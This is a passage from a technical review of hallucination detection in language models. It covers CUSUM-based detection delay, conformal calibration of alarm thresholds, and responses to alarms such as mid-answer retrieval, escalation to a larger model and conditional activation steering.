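The simple CUSUM was the slowest, although CUSUM is optimal when its assumed distributions are correct. It assumed Gaussian distributions, which fit the signals poorly, so it added up the wrong quantity. The estimate of 3.5 nats relies on the same distributions, which is another reason to doubt the bound of 1.3 tokens.

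The delays in the table leave out the onsets that a detector missed. The recurrent CUSUM was the fastest but also caught the fewest onsets, so it may look fast partly because it caught the easy ones. Itkin writes that every detector caught under a third of onsets, but the boosted trees caught 40%. The recurrent CUSUM and the trees are easier to compare at one false alarm per 200 tokens, where their recall was almost the same (0.32 and 0.33). Their delays there were 13.3 and 21.4 tokens, so the recurrent CUSUM does seem to be faster.

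Itkin also calculated an average delay that includes misses, counting each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer after the onset. This average was between 56 and 66 tokens, five or six times the length of an average hallucination.

These recall figures are hard to interpret because Itkin doesn't report a random control. An alarm counts as a catch if it comes at any point after the onset, even long after the hallucinated passage has ended. An alarm before the onset counts as a miss. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens before the onset and 70 from the onset to the end, and a rule raises alarms at random with a 1% chance at each token. The rule has a 55% chance of raising no alarm before the onset, and then a 50% chance of raising one in the remaining text. Its recall is therefore 28%, and its mean delay is about 30 tokens when it catches the onset, or 59 tokens with misses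 included.

The logistic regression did about as well as this random rule. The boosted trees and the recurrent detectors had much shorter delays, so they probably react to the onset. But a recall of 24% or 30% alone doesn't show that a detector beats chance. The positions in this example are invented, although Itkin's figures imply that missed answers had roughly 70 tokens left on average. Real false alarms may also cluster in certain answers, which would change the chance level.

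When Itkin tightened the limit on false alarms from one per 50 tokens to one per 200, the recall of the recurrent CUSUM rose from 0.19 to 0.32 and its mean delay rose from 9.0 to 13.3 tokens. A stricter limit would normally catch fewer onsets, but here it probably also prevented many early alarms, each of which would have made the answer count as a miss.

### Why most of the gain comes from a better score

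The recurrent CUSUM was 19.3 tokens faster than the logistic regression, but most of that gain came from switching to boosted trees rather than from adding up evidence. When Itkin introduced the improvements one at a time, replacing the logistic regression with boosted trees saved 12.9 tokens, feeding the trees' output into a CUSUM saved another 4.5, and replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved the last 1.9.

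Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from scoring each token better, before any evidence was added up. A logistic regression gives each signal a fixed weight, whereas trees can learn, for example, that a low-probability token is suspicious only when the source doesn't support the sentence. Fewer faithful tokens then get high scores, so the threshold can be lower for the same number of false alarms.

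Adding up the evidence accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The 95% interval for this step is 1.8 to 7.1 tokens, so the effect appears to be real. The effect averaged 3.4 tokens when Itkin trained the detectors five times with different random starting points. The last step is too small to distinguish from zero (interval −1.0 to 4.7). An engineer who already has boosted trees could add a CUSUM with one line of code and reach 13.4 tokens, close to the recurrent network's 11.5.

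Rescaling the model's confidence can't shorten the delay at a given false-alarm level. Suppose an engineer decides that the detector is overconfident and halves all the log-likelihood ratios in the earlier example. The sums become 0, 0, 0.6, 1.4, 1.85 and 2.55. False alarms would be much rarer with a limit of 4.6, so the engineer halves the limit to 2.3 to keep them at the same level. The alarm comes at token 6, as before. Doubling the ratios and leaving the limit alone would bring the alarm forward to token 4, but false alarms would also come sooner.

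What matters is how far apart the scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens are, compared with how much the scores vary among faithful tokens. Itkin expresses this as an information rate, the amount of evidence per token that a CUSUM can actually extract from a score:

predicted delay = ln γ / information rate

The rate can't exceed D, and it equals D only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio or a rescaled and shifted version of it. For the recurrent network, the rate was 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated D of 3.5. The predicted delay for one false alarm per 100 tokens is therefore 5.9 tokens. Stretching some parts of the score's scale more than others can change the rate, but the best such adjustment raised it only to 0.87.

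The observed delay of 11.5 tokens is still twice the prediction. The formula assumes independent scores, but the network's scores at neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. A version of the theory that allows for this dependence overestimates the delay, at 126 tokens. It assumes the rule runs long enough for the correlations to fade, but Itkin's detector usually raised its alarm sooner. No existing formula fits this case well, so engineers have to measure the delay.

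Itkin tried adding a signal to the detector by having a model write five more versions of each answer and measuring how strongly they contradicted each sentence of the original. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence, but the retrained detector was no faster. A change to the training objective that reduced the variation among faithful tokens also failed, because it brought the faithful and hallucinated scores closer together by the same proportion.

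Part of the explanation is that the signals for hallucinated tokens differ from those for faithful ones more in spread than in average value. A sum responds mainly to a shift in the average, and for the raw signals that shift amounts to only 0.40 nats. A CUSUM designed to respond to changes in spread and in the relations between signals detected 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best token-by-token score, at a similar delay. It worked only for text from the open models in the collection.

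Itkin suggests probes on hidden states as a source of better evidence, but didn't test them. The probes of Obeso and colleagues are a promising input for a CUSUM, but their AUROC doesn't measure delay, so it doesn't show how quickly a CUSUM using them would raise an alarm.

### What a false-alarm rate means for a whole answer

One false alarm per 100 tokens sounds strict because it corresponds to a rate of 1%. But a reader sees whole answers, and the risk adds up over the tokens, as it did in the biography. If tokens are independent, the share of clean 120-token answers with at least one false alarm is:

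1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.70

To raise an alarm in only 1% of clean answers, the rule needs an average run length of almost 12,000 tokens, since 1 − e^(−120/11,940) is 0.01. This calculation holds if the time to a false alarm is exponential, which Xie and colleagues note is roughly true for rules like CUSUM with a high limit. The table also gives the minimum delay if D is 3.5 nats, and the delay Itkin's formula predicts at the recurrent network's 0.78 nats.

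| Average run length to false alarm | Clean 120-token answers with an alarm | Minimum delay | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 70% | 1.3 tokens | 5.9 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 45% | 1.5 tokens | 6.8 tokens |
| 1,140 tokens | 10% | 2.0 tokens | 9.0 tokens |
| 11,940 tokens | 1% | 2.7 tokens | 12.0 tokens |

Going from the first row to the last makes false alarms about 120 times rarer but only doubles the predicted delay. This is the main attraction of adding up evidence. A CUSUM's limit rises from 4.6 to 9.4. In the earlier example, the sum would reach 9.4 after about eight hallucinated tokens if the evidence continued at the same average rate.

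However, a predicted delay of 12 tokens is longer than the average hallucination in RAGTruth, so many hallucinations would end before the sum reached the limit. After a hallucination ends, the ratios turn negative again on average and the sum starts to fall. The true delays are probably longer than the table's predictions, since the observed delay at a run length of 100 tokens was twice the prediction. Itkin did not test any setting stricter than one false alarm per 200 tokens.

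The 70% may be too high. Neighbouring scores are similar, so one odd but correct passage could set off several false alarms in the same answer. At the same rate per token, fewer answers would then have a false alarm. If false alarms always came in pairs, the share of affected answers would fall to about 45%. An engineer should therefore run the detector on complete clean answers and count how many raise an alarm, instead of estimating that share from the rate per token.

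The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what the alarm triggers. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a system might shade a phrase or look up a claim in the background, because neither does much harm when the text is correct. Stopping the answer at that rate would cut off most correct answers. A system that stops or rewrites text needs a rate close to the one in the last row of the table, and its alarm will usually come after the false statement is complete. It must therefore delay displaying the latest dozen or more tokens, or regenerate the text from the last reset of the sum.

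## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Even with a score and a decision rule, an engineer still has to pick the threshold. Engineers usually do this by running the detector on a calibration set, which consists of labelled answers kept apart from the training data. Researchers call this calibrating the detector, but they also use the word for making a score behave like a probability, and a detector can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in the other.

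### Two meanings of calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model hallucinates, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are hallucinated. Raw scores are often not calibrated. Temperature scaling, a common correction, converts each score s to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides that by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. If T is 2, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.75, 0.67 and 0.33.

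The new numbers may be closer to the true error rates, but the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. A threshold of 0.67 on the new scale flags the same answers as 0.8 did on the old one.

A score can be perfectly calibrated as a probability and still be useless for detection. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.1 matches the error rate but doesn't separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from small models. Self-evaluation was best at separating hallucinated from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. Semantic entropy was best calibrated, with an average gap of about 8 percentage points between predicted and observed error rates, but only after Cherif reversed its scores, which had been higher for correct answers.

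You can choose a threshold to meet an error target with any score whose higher values mean more suspicion of hallucination, such as an entropy, the output of a probe or a CUSUM total. The score doesn't have to be a probability.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking the scores of answers known to be correct. Suppose an engineer has 999 such answers and wants to flag at most 5% of correct answers. The engineer sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as the threshold. The system then flags any new answer that scores above it.

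This works because the score of a new correct answer, if it comes from the same source as the 999, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 50 places, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, whereas Itkin's simple CUSUM assumed bell curves that fitted badly.

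The same method can limit misses if the threshold is set from hallucinated answers instead of correct ones. With 199 hallucinated answers and a target miss rate of 10%, the system flags every answer that scores at or above the 20th-lowest score among them. A new hallucinated answer is missed only if its score is among the lowest 20 of the 200, again a 10% chance.

| Target | Examples needed | Flag scores | Position of the threshold, counting from the smallest |
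|---|---|---|---|
| At most a share α of false alarms | n correct answers | above the threshold | (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up |
| At most a share α of misses | n hallucinated answers | at or above the threshold | (n + 1)α, rounded down |

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate or a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 labelled examples. With fewer, the false-alarm rate can be guaranteed only by flagging nothing, and the miss rate only by flagging everything.

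The false-alarm rule also has a form that gives each answer a number, called a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 29 of the 999 correct answers score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.03. Flagging every answer with a p of 0.05 or less is the same as using the 950th score as the threshold. A p of 0.03 means that only about 3% of correct answers would score this high, not that the answer has a 97% chance of being hallucinated.

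The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this. The assumption fails if the calibration answers came from an older model or easier questions, or if the engineer also trained the detector on those answers.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 999 correct answers, the threshold's true false-alarm rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 199 hallucinated answers and a 10% target, the true miss rate will usually be between about 6% and 15%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks the threshold so that the error rate stays below the target with high probability. To be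 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the engineer would move the threshold in the example from the 950th score to about the 961st.

### When many answers share a score

Tied scores don't break either guarantee, but they can make the detector less useful. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConformalGuard*, using phishing emails rather than hallucinations. They asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing and aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different probabilities.

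| Scores from | Method | Legitimate emails flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Threshold tuned on validation emails | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same after temperature scaling | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal threshold | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Threshold tuned on validation emails | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal threshold | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling changed nothing, as expected. The tuned threshold for Claude missed its target by three percentage points, far too much to be chance with 1,705 legitimate validation emails. The cut-off probably fell on a score that many emails shared, so the rule flagged all of them. For a third classifier with 1,176 distinct scores, the tuned threshold flagged 0.8% and the conformal one 0.6%. Much of the conformal method's advantage here therefore seems to come from how carefully it handles tied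 scores.

No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false-positive rate between 0.1% and the 1% target, so the conformal rule reduced recall by a third. Bista and colleagues got more distinct values by averaging three randomly sampled scores for each email, which raised recall to 73.2% with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. Any hallucination detector that uses a model's self-rated confidence can also have too few distinct scores, since models tend to output round numbers.

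### Calibrating on answers instead of tokens

The tokens of an answer are not exchangeable, so treating each one as a calibration example is unreliable, even though a few answers supply thousands of them. Tokens come in a fixed order, hallucinations are more common near the end of some kinds of text, and neighbouring tokens have similar scores. A thousand tokens may come from only eight or nine answers, so one odd answer could shift the threshold considerably.

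Even a valid false-alarm rate per token would be of little use, since false alarms add up over an answer. The engineer can instead reduce each answer to a single number. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, using the highest score in each successful episode. For text, the engineer would run the detector on 999 complete correct answers, record the highest token score in each, and use the 950th smallest of these as the threshold. A new correct answer raises an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, which by the rank argument happens for at most 5% of correct answers. Similarity between neighbouring tokens doesn't affect this limit, because each answer counts once. The method also works for a CUSUM if the engineer records the highest value the sum reaches in each answer.

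For misses, the recorded score should be the highest one between the onset of the hallucination and the last point at which an alarm would still be useful, perhaps ten tokens later. The threshold then guarantees that alarms are timely, not just that they occur somewhere in the answer.

Long answers have more chances to produce one high score. The 5% false-alarm rate holds across the whole mix of lengths, so the rate will usually be higher for long answers and lower for short ones. The robot study also describes a threshold that changes over time. It follows the average score at each point in successful episodes, with a wider margin where those scores vary more.

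### An average over all questions

Length is one example of a general limit, which is that conformal calibration controls the average over all queries but guarantees nothing about any particular kind. Suppose 80% of a system's questions are about history and 20% are about medicine. A threshold that flags 1% of correct history answers and 21% of correct medical ones meets a 5% target exactly, but doctors using the system would see false alarms on about one in five correct answers.

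An engineer who knows the categories can calibrate each one separately. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks messages between AI agents that manage an electricity grid. It sorts claims into six classes, such as demand forecasts and statements about voltage, and compares each new claim only with correct claims of its own class, so the false-alarm guarantee holds within every class. But each class needs its own labelled examples. A false-alarm target of 1% requires at least 99 correct claims per class, or 594 for all six.

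A single threshold also fails when the mix of topics changes. If medicine grows from 20% of questions to 60%, the overall false-alarm rate in the example rises from 5% to 13%, even though the model answers each kind of question as well as before. Bista and colleagues show that if a share ε of the correct traffic has changed, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most ε. When ε is 1%, that limits the rise to one percentage point, but here ε is 40%, so the limit allows a rise of up to 40 points.

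Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adjust the threshold to the new mix without needing new labels. They developed the method for image classifiers. A second classifier estimates which domain each input belongs to, and the calibration examples from each domain count in proportion to these estimates. Applied to the example, the method would raise the threshold until the weighted average is back at 5%, perhaps with false-alarm rates of 0.5% for history and 8% for medicine:

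0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 8% = 5%

One version averages the estimates over a batch of inputs, as in this calculation. Another sets a separate threshold for each input, so the threshold for a clearly medical question would depend almost entirely on medical examples. Wang and colleagues prove that both versions meet the target if the domain classifier is accurate enough in the sense their proof requires.

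For hallucination detection, they tested a version that doesn't need to know the domains. For each new question, it keeps only the most similar calibration questions, gives the closest ones the most weight, and takes the threshold from the weighted ranking. LLaMA-3-8B answered 100 test mixes of trivia questions and mathematical word problems, with the proportions varying between mixes. On average, recall was roughly on target with both this method and a single fixed threshold, but recall varied much more between mixes with the fixed threshold.

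This version has no proof. Trivia and mathematics are unusually easy to tell apart, so similarity may be a worse guide where a system handles many overlapping topics. All these methods assume that the new mix contains only kinds of question already in the calibration set.

### One threshold, two targets

An engineer may not be able to meet targets for both false alarms and misses with a given score. Suppose the 950th smallest score among the 999 correct answers is 0.6, and the 20th smallest among the 199 hallucinated ones is 0.4. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.6, and limiting misses to 10% requires one of at most 0.4, so no threshold meets both targets. The engineer can relax one of the targets or look for a better score. Rescaling the score can't help, because it moves both limits together.

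*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tests candidate thresholds against both targets and sets no threshold if none of them passes.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows what can happen when a detector with a weak score has to limit how many hallucinations it misses. The detector compares an answer with the documents supplied to the model. Its score averages three measures: the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the closest document, how weakly the documents imply the answer's least supported sentence, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the documents. Sinha used hallucinated answers to set a threshold meant to catch 95% of them, then measured how many correct answers the detector flagged.

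| Benchmark | Source of the hallucinated answers | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Recall was close to the target every time, so the guarantee held. But on HaluEval the detector reached that recall by flagging every correct answer as well. Flagging 95% of answers at random would also catch 95% of hallucinations, with a false-alarm rate of 95%. The detector did worse than that on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth.

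On Natural Questions, hallucinated answers averaged 0.49 and correct ones 0.11, and a threshold of 0.474 separated them completely. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, with a wide spread around both, because an error such as one wrong date barely changes an answer's embedding. To catch 95% of the hallucinated answers there, the threshold had to drop to 0.06, which was so low that it flagged every correct answer too.

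The swapped answers also show the danger of calibrating on artificial errors. With the threshold set at 0.474, the 95% guarantee would apply only to swapped answers. The detector would miss about five in six hallucinations like those in HaluEval, assuming their scores follow a bell curve.

Sinha concludes that the limitation is in measuring similarity and that detection requires reasoning about the facts. As evidence, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% of the correct HaluEval answers when asked to judge them. But it caught just 67% of the hallucinated answers, and its false-alarm rate at 95% recall is unknown. At about 67% recall, the similarity score flagged roughly 78% of correct answers, so the judge is clearly better, though not proven fit for a 95% target. The 50% false-alarm rate for WikiBio is imprecise because only about 19 of its 238 texts are faithful, and the true rate could be anywhere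 from 30% to 70%.

### Combining several scores

Combining several scores can improve a detector, but flagging an answer whenever any one score looks suspicious produces too many false alarms. With four independent scores, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, 34% of correct answers would be flagged.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, solve this with conformal p-values, which put all the scores on the same scale. Their method samples 20 answers to a question and computes four measures of disagreement: two versions of semantic entropy, a measure of shared wording, and one based on a graph of how similar the answers are. Each measure gets a p-value from 1,000 calibration questions that the model answers correctly almost every time. The method then sorts the four p-values and compares each with its own limit:

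limit for the j-th smallest p-value = α / ((1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)) × j/4

The sum of fractions allows for the measures being related, and ε is a small margin for the finite calibration set. If α is 10% and ε is negligible, the limits for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit, so one very low p-value is enough, as are two fairly low ones. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.023, 0.30 and 0.60. The smallest is above 0.012, but the second smallest is below 0.024, so the method flags the question.

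With a large enough calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays below α with high probability. The method offers no such guarantee for recall, because it makes no assumption about how hallucinations score. Recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% was as follows for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and on conversational questions about a passage (CoQA):

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
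| Semantic entropy | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Semantic entropy with different grouping | 86.6% | 65.8% |
| Graph of similarities | 85.9% | 63.1% |
| Shared wording | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| All four combined | 88.0% | 65.1% |

Shared wording was the worst single score on one set and the best on the other. Combining the scores is useful mainly because the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which one will work. The combination had the highest recall on TriviaQA for three of the four models, but on CoQA it didn't have the highest recall for any of them and trailed the best score by up to 4.4 percentage points.

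The experiments don't test the guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are fewer than the theory requires, and they adjusted the limits by experiment to reach a false-alarm rate of 10%. Sampling 20 answers also makes the method too slow to run at each token.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute a score from a single new answer by comparing its token entropies with those pooled from many correct answers. They find the share of pooled entropies below the new answer's mean entropy and the share below its highest entropy. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. For example, if the mean is above 60% of the pooled entropies and the maximum is above 98%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.98), or 0.77.

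Across 80 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the plain average of the entropies. A small difference is expected, because converting the mean to a share is another rescaling that preserves the order. Only the maximum can change the ranking, and it adds little in long answers. If the entropies of 120 tokens behave like random draws from the reference, as the theory assumes, the highest entropy will on average exceed 99% of the reference values even when the answer is correct. Villani and colleagues computed the AUROC on the same answers that supplied the reference.

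They also prove a limit on the false-alarm rate, which shrinks as answers get longer:

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2 × m × g² / (ln d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens, d is the vocabulary size, and g is how far the mean entropy must rise above its usual value to trigger an alarm. With 120 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and a g of 0.3, the formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 86%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 2,300 tokens. Ranking the scores of complete correct answers guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at any length.

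The proof also assumes that the token entropies of a correct answer are independent. Villani and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.06 between neighbouring entropies, and 80.5% of answers were consistent with no correlation. But most of their answers were short, and in an answer of 20 tokens the usual test detects only correlations above about 0.44, so it would miss moderate dependence.

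### Why correct examples are not enough

Setting a threshold to limit false alarms requires only correct answers, which are often easier to collect than hallucinated ones, but the threshold could miss every hallucination. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result about what any detector can learn from correct examples alone.

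In their idealised setting, each possible world is a set of true statements, and a language model is the set of statements it can produce. The detector is given the possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it is always correct about whether the model can produce a false statement.

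Suppose all statements are numbered and the model produces every one of them. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. After seeing true statements up to number 500, the detector can't determine whether number 501 is also true. More true examples leave the same problem at a higher number. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when the real world could eventually be identified from those statements, and few infinite collections of worlds allow that.

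(Their own illustration, in which world i contains the multiples of i, is a poor one. They say no detector exists for it, but the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals i and identifies the world.)

Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector eventually receives every statement, each marked true or false, it can check whether the model produces any of the false ones. It will raise an alarm after finitely many steps if the model hallucinates, and never otherwise.

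The theorem concerns deciding with certainty, given unlimited data, whether a model ever hallucinates. It doesn't cover judging whether a particular answer is false, so it doesn't rule out useful detectors trained without labelled errors. Villani and colleagues built a version of their score from unlabelled answers, and it performed as well as the version that used labels. This worked because they had already assumed that high entropy indicates hallucination, but only labelled errors can show how often that is true. The positive half of the theorem also requires perfect labels, which automatic labellers don't supply.

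## What happens after an alarm, and whether selective intervention helps

A calibrated threshold limits how often a detector raises a false alarm, but the harm each one does depends on the response.

| Response | What the system does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text | Highlights the suspect words | The reader checks or distrusts a correct statement |
| Abstaining | Replaces the answer with "I don't know" | The reader loses a correct answer |
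| Retrieving documents | Searches, then continues with the results in the prompt | A delay, and irrelevant text that may mislead the model |
| Calling a larger model | Discards the answer and asks a more capable model | The price and delay of a second answer |
| Contrastive decoding | Runs the model again on a degraded input and adjusts the logits | About twice the computation at each step, and possible damage to correct text |
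| Activation steering | Adds a vector to the hidden state | Almost no computation, but possible damage to correct text |

Marking suspect text and abstaining don't correct anything. Obeso and colleagues estimated that abstaining can also eliminate about half of the answers that would have been correct. Retrieval and a larger model can supply a fact that the first model lacks. Contrastive decoding and steering help only when the right information is already in the model or its input, as it is when the model describes an image.

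### Retrieving documents in the middle of an answer

Retrieval-augmented systems often search only once, before the model answers. *DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can also search while the model is answering, using two classifiers to decide when.

The early classifier, a small recurrent network, runs before the model writes. Its input is the entropy of attribution scores, which estimate how much each token of the question influences the model. If the classifier's output exceeds 0.5, the system searches straight away. Guo and colleagues trained the network on questions from Wikipedia, labelling each by whether Llama-2-7B's answer contained the reference answer.

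The real-time classifier then judges each token as the model writes it. To train it, Guo and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles off at a name, let the model continue, and compared the names in the continuation with those in the article. They counted a name without a close match as a hallucination. These labels are rough because the model can continue with a true fact that the article omits.

Suppose the model writes "The film was directed by Jane Holt, who was born in Leeds" and the classifier flags "Leeds". The system then does the following:

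1. It cuts the text off at the flagged token.
2. It collects the names in the text, drops the flagged ones, and ranks the rest as search terms. "Jane Holt" stays in and "Leeds" doesn't.
3. It retrieves documents in stages. If it needs five, it takes two first, adds any new terms they contain to the search, and searches again.
4. It gives the model the documents, the question and the shortened answer, and the model continues from the cut.

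The table compares this with simpler ways of timing the search. It shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that matched the reference on four sets of questions, most of which require several facts.

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6% | 18.4% | 13.9% | 65.9% |
| Once, at the start | 16.9% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 64.5% |
| After every fixed number of tokens | 11.2% | 14.6% | 17.2% | 63.4% |
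| After every sentence | 18.9% | 21.4% | 17.8% | 62.9% |
| When a token has a low probability | 14.3% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 62.7% |
| DioR | 26.6% | 27.4% | 20.1% | 65.9% |

Searching at fixed intervals gave worse answers than never searching on three of the four sets, so an unnecessary search can make an answer worse as well as take time. Searching selectively doesn't always help either. The low-probability rule from FLARE, an earlier system, did no better than never searching on any set, and on StrategyQA even DioR only matched the model without retrieval.

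Timing accounts for part of DioR's advantage. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real-time classifier with a low-probability rule and left the rest of the system unchanged, the HotpotQA score fell from 27.4% to 22.3%. That is still well above FLARE's 14.9%, so much of the gain over FLARE probably comes from better search terms, better handling of documents and the early classifier. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of searches constant. DioR's scores in the table are the best of three search methods on each dataset, which overstates its advantage if the simpler systems had only one.

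### Calling a larger model

A company can save money by letting a small model answer most questions and paying for a larger one only when the small one seems to be hallucinating. Zhao, Zhou and Qin (2025), in *Invoke Interfaces Only When Needed*, propose a score for this, AttenHScore, which adds up the following over a window of tokens:

contribution of a token = −p × ln p × e^A

Here p is the highest probability the model gave to any candidate at that step, and A is the greatest attention weight from any later token to this one. A token with a p of 0.9 and an A of 0.2 contributes 0.12. One with a p of 0.4 and an A of 0.5 contributes 0.60, because the prediction was less certain and a later token attended to it more strongly. Oddly, −p × ln p is largest when p is about 0.37, so lowering the second token's p to 0.05 would reduce its contribution to 0.25, even though the prediction would be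 far less certain.

A long answer has several windows, and its score is the highest window total. The threshold is the average score of all answers so far. The small model's first five answers set the starting threshold, and the system keeps them whatever their scores. If they score 0.8, 1.1, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.0, the threshold starts at 1.0. If the sixth answer scores 1.6, the system discards it and calls the larger model. The threshold then rises to 1.1.

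This rule needs no labels, but it isn't tied to the error rate. If scores are spread evenly around their average, the system sends about half of all questions to the larger model, whether the small one is wrong 5% or 50% of the time. An operator with even a few hundred labelled answers would do better to calibrate the threshold on them.

The score itself did well on questions about a supplied passage. With Llama-3-8B on the CoQA set, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.58 for perplexity and 0.79 for the best method that needs ten answers. On short trivia answers, it was no better than perplexity (0.83 against 0.84). Answer length may explain some of this difference. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference, so a long answer that contains the right fact can count as wrong. A score summed over tokens tends to be higher for long answers, which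 would help it predict such labels.

### Steering only when a condition holds

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a gate designed to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Its behaviour vector pushes the model towards refusing, and its condition vector represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the push. To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues ran the model on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, averaged the hidden states over each prompt, and took the direction in which these averages varied most.

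new hidden state = h + g × α × v

This is ordinary steering along the behaviour vector v, except for the gate g. The gate is 1 if the hidden state is sufficiently aligned with the condition vector and 0 otherwise. A search over labelled prompts selects the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, the system adds the behaviour vector at every later step.

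In one example, Lee and colleagues asked a small model to name two countries that use the euro. It refused under constant steering and answered under CAST, but the first "country" it named was the European Union. The gate prevented a needless refusal but didn't make the answer correct. A condition vector might similarly detect questions about invented treaties, and the system could then abstain or search. However, a gate that checks only the prompt can't react to an error that appears during the answer, such as a false date at token 60.

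CAST changes every entry of the hidden state once its gate is open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a separate gate for each entry, which opens only if the entry passes two tests:

- The entry must distinguish wanted from unwanted text in general. With 700 examples of each, this means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.
- Its current value must be more typical of unwanted text. The method fits one bell curve to the entry's values in wanted text and another to those in unwanted text, then compares how likely the current value is under each.

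Suppose an entry averages 0.5 in polite text and 2.0 in toxic text, with the same spread in both. A value of 1.8 is more likely in toxic text than in polite text, so the method changes it. The method leaves a value of 0.7 alone, since changing it would disturb the model for no benefit.

On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, 6.5% of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic without steering, 3.7% with CAST, and 2.1% with CAST and the extra gates. Adding the gates to another method, which varies the steering strength according to a probe, reduced the rate from 3.5% to 0.5%. For each method, Fereidouni and colleagues report the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within 5% and a general-knowledge score within 3% of the original model's. Small differences between methods may therefore be luck.

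### Detecting a hallucination without being able to correct it

A fixed direction can plausibly reduce toxicity because toxicity is a property of style, but it can't contain facts such as everyone's date of birth. At best, it could make the model more likely to use a correct fact it has learned.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on text in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*. A probe reads the hidden state at each step, and the method intervenes if the probe gives a hallucination probability above 0.45. Of the 50 hidden-state entries that most raise the probe's score, it reduces any that exceed a limit, set at the entry's 80th percentile in truthful answers. The reduction is the excess over the limit multiplied by the probe's output and a fixed strength of 0.9. For example, if an entry is 3.0, its limit is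 2.0 and the probe's output is 0.8, the reduction is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

With LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions rose by four percentage points, which is four more correct answers on the 100 questions used. Two other measures of truthfulness rose by only 0.003 each. Yocam and colleagues also report that perplexity and general knowledge didn't change. That would make sense if the gate almost never opened on ordinary text, but then those tests would barely measure the harm the method does when the gate opens by mistake.

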